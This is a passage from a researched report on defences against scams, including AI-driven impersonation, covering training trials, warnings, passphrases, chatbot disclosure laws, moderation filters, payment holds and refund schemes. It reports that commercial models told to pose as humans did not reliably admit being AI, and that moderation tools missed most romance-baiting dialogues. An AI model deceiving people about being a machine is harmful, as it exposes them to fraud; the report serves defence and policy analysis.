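The most encouraging result against scams comes from *ShieldUp!* (2025), a trial of a phone game with 3,000 people in India. Players spent about 15 minutes going through staged scams and learning the tricks behind them, such as false urgency. Other participants watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers.

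People who had played the scam game recognised more scams than either other group. Both they and the people who had watched the videos also became warier of genuine offers such as cashback. After 21 days this wariness had faded, but the players were still better at recognising scams. This is consistent with the game raising d′ and only briefly moving the threshold. But the researchers did not contact the unrelated-game group again, so some of the lasting improvement could come from taking the test more than once.

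In Nigeria, a more conventional lesson did not improve small-business owners' overall accuracy in judging fraud, although the trial could have missed a gain of less than about 5 percentage points. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) tested 780 owners on 20 scenarios, half of them fraudulent, after either no lesson or up to 25 minutes of teaching on warning signs. After the most intensive lesson, people accepted genuine messages about 5 points less often and caught frauds 3 points more often, but the evidence for either change is weak. As in Kenya, the clearest effect was on confidence.

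### Phishing training at work

Employers run much larger programmes against phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that imitates a trusted message to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Clicking the link opened a training page for four-fifths of the staff and an error page for the rest.

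The groups assigned to training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 2% of staff clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, so someone who avoided one fake could easily click on a later one.

The 1.7 points measure the effect of the whole programme, not the value of the lesson, because only people who clicked saw the lesson. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of all sessions. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Among those who got a static page instead, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.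 That could also be misleading, since only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons.

Ho and colleagues counted clicks on fake emails but not how often staff ignored genuine ones. The control group's click rate averaged 13.8% across the ten emails. If staff simply became more suspicious of all email, a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations in their threshold would produce the whole 1.7-point reduction, even if they got no better at telling fakes from genuine messages. A hospital could then lose more from missed genuine messages than it saved through fewer clicks on fakes.

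In an earlier 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that this kind of training did not make them more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by the same group, found that training worked equally well when it came later, that rewards did not help, and that employees could become overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, trained staff in the follow-up did no better than staff who only got emails warning of consequences. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, which raises their estimate of p.

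### Warnings at the moment of risk

Reed warblers reject eggs that closely match their own far more often after seeing a cuckoo on the nest. A well-timed warning could similarly make people suspicious of one payment or call, but not of everything. It would alert them that deception is more likely than usual, so it wouldn't have to improve their judgement.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes to a scammer, and a bank's system flags 80% of these payments and 2% of genuine ones. About 3.8% of flagged payments are then scams, which is 38 times the usual rate, but customers still see about 25 false alarms for every correct warning. A person who has dismissed many false alarms has some reason to dismiss the next warning, so alert fatigue can begin even with a fairly good system.

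The evidence that people respond to warnings is mixed. In a South Korean experiment reported in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people watched a video of a simulated phone scam and answered questions at each stage. A single warning during the call did not significantly raise their suspicion (p = 0.339). Byrne and colleagues also found that a general on-screen warning, without a lesson, had no clear effect on whether people recognised fraud.

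The Australian bank NAB reports more success. In two months, its customers abandoned payments worth 48.5 million Australian dollars after seeing its alerts, according to *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). But some of those payments may have been genuine, which would make them false rejections, and some customers might have stopped anyway. Measuring how much the warnings saved would require a comparison with similar customers who saw no alert.

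In a survey of UK adults reported by The Paypers, only 33% said they read fraud warnings before paying. According to FF News' *Banks' Scam Warnings Failing to Stop Customers from Taking Risks*, one of the organisations behind the survey was Tunic Pay, which sells fraud prevention to banks and so has an interest in showing that existing warnings fail.

The survey also doesn't show that repetition is the cause. At the hospital, staff completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones, so Ho and colleagues blame the low completion rate on lack of interest rather than fatigue. In Nigeria, accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points with each successive scenario, or nearly 6 points from the first to the last. Tiredness might explain that, but judging 20 scenarios in a row is unlike seeing an occasional alert.

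A warning at the time of payment may also come too late. James Roberts, Commonwealth Bank's head of fraud, points out in the bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* that the deception has already worked by then. After weeks of romance-baiting, the victim thinks the money is going into an investment a friend recommended, and the scammer may have told them to expect a warning. An alert when a new contact first mentions investing would have less trust to overcome. A bank can also hold the payment, which works even if the customer ignores the warning.

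### Checks that don't depend on manner

Recognising a voice no longer does much to confirm who is calling. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which listeners identified cloned voices as AI only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. The checks in the next table don't depend on how the caller sounds.

| Check | What it changes | How it can fail |
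|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number you already have | Raises d′, and lowers C because a genuine caller loses only a few minutes | The impostor supplies the number, controls the real account, or keeps the victim on the line |
| Asking for an agreed passphrase | Raises d′ | Someone overhears it, an impostor tricks a relative into revealing it, or the real person forgets it |
| Asking about shared history | Raises d′ if outsiders can't find the answer | Old messages, social media or data brokers give it away |
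| Asking a third person | Raises d′ by adding information or a calmer judgement | The third person hears only the victim's version, or the impostor persuades the victim to keep the matter secret |

Pressure to hurry can defeat all of these defences by giving the victim a reason to skip the check. Besides lowering C, calling back requires no skill at spotting fakes, so it should work as well against a perfect voice clone as against a poor one.

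Support for the call-back and the family passphrase comes mainly from expert advice rather than trials. AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes a fraud specialist who recommends that families agree on a code word, and that they hang up and ring the relative if the caller doesn't use it. ConsumerAffairs (2026) gives similar advice, and StaySafeOnline's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* extends it to the workplace. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how many families have a passphrase, remember it, or would ask for it in an emergency.

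A passphrase, like the call that fairy-wren chicks learn in the egg, works only while outsiders don't know it. Suppose a frightened relative on the phone forgets it 10% of the time and an impostor knows it 2% of the time. Asking for it then distinguishes relatives from impostors with a d′ of about 3.3, more than twice the 1.5 that people achieved when judging whether a voice belonged to a machine. But if people ask for it in only a fifth of such phone calls, they will expose fewer than a fifth of the impostors.

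In a trial in Nigeria, Byrne and colleagues gave participants a five-digit code, or let them choose one, and told them it would confirm that future messages were genuine. Three weeks later, they texted everyone to ask for their month and year of birth, and included the code in only some of the texts. About 28% of people sent the information when the text included their code and 25% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

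Many people who did not reply said they had been busy or had forgotten, so the researchers consider the result inconclusive. A separate problem is that a code protects people only if they notice when it is missing. The 25% gave personal information to a sender who had not used the agreed code, although the request was minor and really did come from the researchers.

Questions about shared history need no preparation, but they are less secure. Knutsson warns in *AI voice scams can clone your family's voice* that scammers buy profiles from data brokers that include relatives' names and other personal details. In the experiments on imitating acquaintances, researchers gave models years of a person's private messages, which would answer many such questions. A scammer could get the same material by hijacking an account. The best question is about something the two people did together and never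 wrote down. Even then, a wrong answer may not end the deception. In the week-long trial of undisclosed agents, the AI forgot volunteers' names, and they accepted its apology for being forgetful.

A third person can help because the impostor has not spent weeks winning that person's trust. The best evidence for pooling judgements comes from workplaces. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and that staff kept reporting over long periods. If each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting a fake, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 recipients will report it. But a romance-baiting victim is often the only person who sees the messages, and an agent can write different ones for everybody, so a friend's advice is useful only if the victim asks for it.

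### The cost of challenging someone

Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother, received a call from someone who claimed to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter, and heard what sounded like her daughter's voice. The scam failed when she learned the girl was safe on a ski trip. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her testimony, in which she asked how often anyone stops a desperate relative to verify who they are, and answered "more than likely, never."

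Challenging a genuine partner can hurt them, and that harm counts towards C. Under the earlier C/(B + C) rule, someone who could lose $10,000 to a scammer, but who fears losing a friendship worth $2,000 to them, should speak up only if the chance of fraud exceeds about 17%. Staying silent while fairly suspicious can therefore be consistent with the rule. Training that raises d′ may not change how such a person acts, just as a host may keep an egg it has recognised as foreign.

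Making it less awkward to challenge someone may work better. If a family agrees in advance to ask for a passphrase whenever anyone requests money, the question can become routine instead of an accusation. Saying "I'll ring you straight back" is even less awkward, since it doesn't require the person to admit any suspicion. A trial could compare families who agree always to ask with families who have a passphrase but no such rule.

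Shame makes it harder for victims to seek help after a scam. Kubilay and colleagues note that victims often feel guilty and keep quiet to avoid stigma. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), a small survey in India, 73.3% of the victims who had paid a scammer would not say how much. Embarrassment is a plausible reason, though some may have considered the amount private.

PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank* reports that 53% of victims who told their bank got most or all of their money back, compared with 12% of those who didn't. The gap probably overstates the benefit of reporting, because people may be more likely to report losses that they think the bank can recover. But a bank can try to stop or reverse a payment only if it knows about it, so a victim who reports quickly may reduce B even after trusting the wrong person.

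## Defences run by banks, platforms and governments

Someone chatting with an impostor sees one conversation, while a bank, a dating site or a police force can see thousands. Institutions therefore get more practice at recognising impostors than individuals do. They can also change things a victim can't, such as how quickly money leaves an account, but their mistakes affect more people.

### Disclosure law in the European Union

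Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide conversational agents to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that people must get this notice by the first interaction at the latest. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant" or adding a watermark that only software can read. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

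A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to a machine. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the Commission reads this exception narrowly because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one in a particular conversation. The Turing-test experiments support that view. Another exception covers systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, so police could presumably use an undisclosed agent to talk to scammers.

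Under the guidelines, AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or write emails for someone else should disclose that they are machines and name the person they act for. Naming that person may be more useful than disclosing that the agent is a machine, because that person is the one who gains from a deception. In Erlei's markets, too, customers cared more about whose interests the AI served than about whether the expert was a machine.

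The duty covers only direct interaction, so if a customer service worker uses AI to draft replies and then sends them, the customer need not be told. All 34 scam insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues used ChatGPT in much the same way. Most of the AI use the insiders described would fall outside the duty even if the syndicates obeyed EU law.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to finished AI systems, not to the general-purpose models underneath them. The European Commission only encourages model developers to build in disclosure. Someone who turns a freely available model into a chatbot and offers it to the public becomes responsible for telling users that they are talking to an AI.

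### Chatbot laws in US states

The United States has no comparable federal law. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Washington's law also requires providers to stop the chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors.

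Many of the laws also require reminders during long conversations. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the intervals for eleven states.

| States | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None | Every three hours |

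Someone who chats for two hours at a time would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. People who do see one usually already know that their companion is a machine, though the reminder might still prompt them to stop chatting.

Nearly all these laws exempt chatbots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service. However, the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit anyone from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. This would cover a firm that saves on wages by letting customers believe its chatbot is an employee.

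Newer laws to protect children do more than require labels. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature in companion chatbots for under-18s, including pretending to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York's existing companion law has a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

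Most of the twelve state laws also require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from manipulating minors or making them emotionally dependent. These rules might cover the appeals that some companion apps make when a user says goodbye. In the threshold model, the rules lower B, the loss from trusting the wrong partner, because they limit what an app can take from a user. They can therefore help people who already know they are talking to a machine.

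### Why labels bind only honest operators

Disclosure laws deter scam syndicates less than they deter companies with a name, an office and a bank account, because syndicates already commit far more serious crimes and expect to escape punishment. Courts can punish only the operators police find, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of people behind romance-baiting are ever caught. At those odds, the threat of a €15 million fine amounts to an expected loss of less than €7,500. Legal punishment does at least fall on the parasite, whereas a retaliating cuckoo punishes its host.

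People also cannot rely on models to identify themselves as AI. Commercial models did not do so reliably when Gressel and colleagues instructed them to pose as people.

A disclosure law makes it more reasonable to guess that an unlabelled sender is human. Suppose that 1,000 messages from strangers include 700 from honest people, 250 from honest companies' agents and 50 from scam agents. If every honest company labels its agent and no scammer does, 750 messages have no label. Machines wrote 30% of all the messages but only 6.7% of the unlabelled ones.

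Scam agents sent 5% of all the messages and 6.7% of the unlabelled ones, so an unlabelled stranger is slightly more likely to be an impostor than a stranger was before the law. A person who treats the missing label as a sign of safety will lower their threshold for trusting a stranger when they should raise it slightly.

Labels also affect trust in honest agents, which in the partner-choice game fell at first and rose with experience.

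### Filters and friendly conversation

AI companies also offer moderation tools that scan messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on invented dialogues, 250 of each kind. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days of chat, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered the tool.

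| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Whenever a tool flagged a romance-baiting dialogue, it had misread a harmless message. For example, one tool classed "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

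The tax scams were short and full of threats and urgency, which Llama Guard could recognise. The other two tools mainly look for abusive language, so they missed every kind of scam. Romance-baiting consists of compliments, questions about the other person's day and stories about the past until the scammer brings up money. An honest admirer writes much the same things, so d′, which measures how well the two can be told apart, is close to zero for a single message.

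OpenAI's tool flagged romance-baiting 47 times as often as ordinary chat. It might have detected something useful, but if the ordinary chats were much shorter, length could explain the whole difference, because a longer conversation gives a filter more chances to make a mistake. Over 280 messages, a false alarm on one message in about 1,300 would be enough to flag 18.8% of dialogues.

GPT-4.1 wrote all the dialogues in the test, although three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the romance-baiting ones. Real scammers may be clumsier. The tools tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

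Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. This should raise d′, but often nobody except the victim sees the whole conversation. Scammers persuade promising targets to move to encrypted apps, where the dating site or social network can't detect them. The dating site may see the first messages, the AI company may see the friendly chat that follows, and the bank may see only the payment. These companies could share what they know, but that would mean examining the private conversations of many honest couples.

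Better filters would also push criminals towards open models, which they can run on their own computers without any company's filter.

### Holding payments

A victim loses money only when a payment goes through, however convincing the impostor is. Holding the payment lowers B by giving the victim time to have doubts or talk to someone. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

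A delay may not help someone who has trusted the scammer for weeks. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of a person they believe is being scammed, even if that person insists on paying. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it. This replaces the victim's threshold with the police's, so a mistaken order would stop someone from spending their own money as they wish.

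Scammers can adapt to payment holds by asking for several small payments, telling victims what to say to the bank, or moving the money through cryptocurrency.

### Refunding victims

The UK also requires banks and payment firms to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into authorising a transfer. The rules took effect in October 2024 and cover losses up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud. Seers reports for Reuters that no other country requires such refunds.

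The rules do not cover customers who were grossly negligent or transfers involving accounts outside the UK, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. A victim of romance baiting who moves money to their own cryptocurrency account and then sends it to a fake trading site may also get nothing back.

Victims covered by the rules usually recover most of their money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they got back 89% of the value of their claims in the first quarter of 2026, and £249.6 million over 12 months.

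It is less clear whether the rules reduce fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that APP fraud fell materially and that the benefits exceeded the costs in the short term. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the evaluation found that losses fell by £73 million a year and that there were about 35,000 fewer cases. But industry figures reported by Seers show that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

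Both can be right. The review dates each case by when the victim paid, while the industry dates it by when the bank closed the claim, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* explains. Some of the industry's 2025 cases therefore began before 2025. The two sets of figures also cover different payments. Frontier Economics adds that part of the fall may be fraud moving to payments that the rules don't cover.

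City AM reports that in 2025 losses to impersonation scams fell by 12%, while those to romance scams rose by 23% and those to investment scams by 40%. This may be because banks find it easier to stop a sudden payment to a supposed police officer than one that follows months of friendship. The totals aren't enough to confirm this, because scammers may have changed tactics.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, argues in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds help victims but do not stop fraud, and it wants stronger duties for social media companies. Its members pay the refunds, so it has an interest in spreading the cost. But the argument has some force, since a bank usually becomes involved only after the scammer has won the victim's trust elsewhere.

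### Whether refunds make people careless

A refund lowers B for the victim by moving most of the loss to the banks. In the earlier example, someone who expects to recover 89% of a $10,000 loss risks only $1,100. If they can't tell impostors from genuine strangers, they should accept everyone until impostors exceed about 4% of strangers, instead of 0.5%. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else pays for the consequences.

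The review found no significant moral hazard, possibly because few people know about the refunds. In a survey of victims by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), only a small minority were confident they had heard of the new policy. Over a third said they had received no refund, and around half of those had never asked for one. People may become less careful as the policy becomes better known, though victims of romance scams lose more than money.

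Making banks bear fraud losses can also improve detection, because it gives them a stronger reason to look for fraud. According to A&O Shearman, the firms that previously had the most fraud improved the most.

Australia and Singapore have taken a narrower approach. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is meant to make banks, phone companies and online platforms take reasonable steps against scams. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that fails to do so, but they have no automatic right to a refund. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks and phone companies pay for certain phishing losses if they neglected specific duties. The framework does not cover payments that victims authorised, so it excludes most romance and investment scams.

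Reported scam losses fell by about 26% in Australia in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, and by about 13% in Singapore in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. Australia's framework was not yet law at the time, and Singapore's police could not yet restrict victims' accounts, so neither measure can be credited with the fall in losses.

### Proving who is calling

Banks and phone companies can also make it harder to fake an identity. In the United States, phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to confirm that the caller has the right to use the number on the screen. This raises d′ against a scammer who fakes a bank's number, but not against one who rents a real number. The signature can also get lost when a call passes through older equipment.

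*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes a more ambitious proposal. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then gives them a digital credential to keep on a phone. When a website requires proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. It also creates a different pseudonym for each website, so that websites cannot combine their records about one person. If a website bans a pseudonym, the holder can't use the same credential to open another account there.

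The credential can lower p, the share of impostors, by limiting how many accounts one operator can open. It does not show whether its holder is honest, and a holder can let an AI agent use it. Unlike the signature on an egg, which marks one particular individual, a credential that hides the holder's name cannot show a mother that a message came from her son.

A credential's value as a defence depends on how much criminals must pay to obtain one. In the earlier example, a scammer using a cheap model made an average profit of $46 from each person who replied. If a website bans each account after ten replies, the scammer can profit from any credential that rents for less than $460. If it bans each account after one reply, the limit falls to $46. Credentials therefore work best on websites that find and remove scammers quickly.

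Some people would probably rent out their credentials for much less than that. Scam compounds could also obtain hundreds of genuine credentials by forcing trafficked workers to enrol.

World ID, the best-known working system, was already running when Adler and colleagues published their proposal. It scans users' irises to confirm that each is a unique person. One of its founders is Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Concerns about personal data led Kenya to suspend World ID's enrolment in 2023 and Spain to order it to stop collecting data in 2024. The worry about a market in credentials has some basis, because police in Singapore investigated people suspected of trading World ID accounts in 2024.

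EU countries are due to offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets can hold many kinds of official proof on a phone. The European Commission suggests that they could also store proof of an AI agent's identity and permissions. An honest agent could then show whom it represents in a way that is hard for an impostor to copy.

Critics of such systems worry most about privacy and exclusion. A badly designed credential could let its issuer and a website work together to identify a user. A government could require a credential for reading or posting online and withdraw it from its opponents. People who lack documents or cannot complete a biometric scan might be unable to get one.

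### Telling victims during the scam

In January 2024 the FBI began Operation Level Up, in which agents look for people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and contact them. According to the FBI's annual report for 2024, the agents had notified 4,323 people, 76% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the operation saved them about $285 million, or roughly $66,000 each.

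That estimate depends on how much more the victims would have paid without the operation, which nobody can observe. A comparison with similar victims whom the FBI contacted later would be better evidence. The estimated savings are also small, equal to about 4% of the $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI recorded in 2025.

Still, the 76% figure suggests that the agents reach people whom general warnings have missed. They can bring information from outside the conversation, such as other complaints about the same trading website. That information raises d′ even when the scammer's messages look perfectly genuine, and it lowers B if the victim stops paying.

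A call from a stranger claiming to be from the FBI looks like a scam itself, and criminals do pose as federal agents. A scammer can also warn the victim to expect such a call and ignore it. The victim's safest response is to look up the local FBI office's number and call it. Learning of the scam can also be devastating, and the agents referred 42 of the people they contacted for suicide intervention.

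### Who pays for false rejections

An institution that treats an honest person as an impostor often bears little of the cost itself.

| Measure | False rejection | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure label | A customer avoids a useful, honest agent because of the label | The customer and the company |
| Content filter | The filter blocks a harmless message | The user |
| Payment hold | A genuine payment arrives late | The customer and the person they are paying |
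| Refund rules | The bank refuses an honest claim | The victim |
| Personhood credential | The issuer turns away a real person | The person, on every website that requires the credential |
| Victim notification | Police wrongly say that a genuine partner is a scammer | The couple or the honest business |

Refund rules can worsen the problem of needless holds on payments. Which?, a British consumer organisation, puts the average loss to authorised push payment (APP) fraud at more than £2,300. Suppose a £2,300 payment looks doubtful and a needless hold would cost the bank £5 in staff time and the customer £50 in trouble. If the payment proved fraudulent, the bank would have to refund half the loss, or £1,150. Considering only its own costs, the bank should hold the payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 5/1,155, or about 0.4%. Considering everyone's costs would raise that threshold to 55/2,355,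 or about 2.3%.

The bank in this example would therefore hold many payments for which the delay does more harm than good. Without any duty to refund, it would hold too few, since it would lose nothing by letting a fraudulent payment through. The risk of losing customers gives a bank some reason not to delay too many payments, but a person who has trouble opening an account elsewhere can't easily leave.

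Laws to protect children create a similar problem for adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that California's new law requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults must therefore go through an age check or use a more restricted chatbot. LaCasse reports that New York requires companies to offer at least one way to check age without a government identity document, and to delete the data afterwards. Those rules reduce the harm to adults who have no such document or don't want to share it.

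A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce C, the harm done by rejecting an honest partner, for most of these measures. But scammers can appeal too, and a language model can write a convincing appeal as easily as a friendly message, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a visit to a bank branch.
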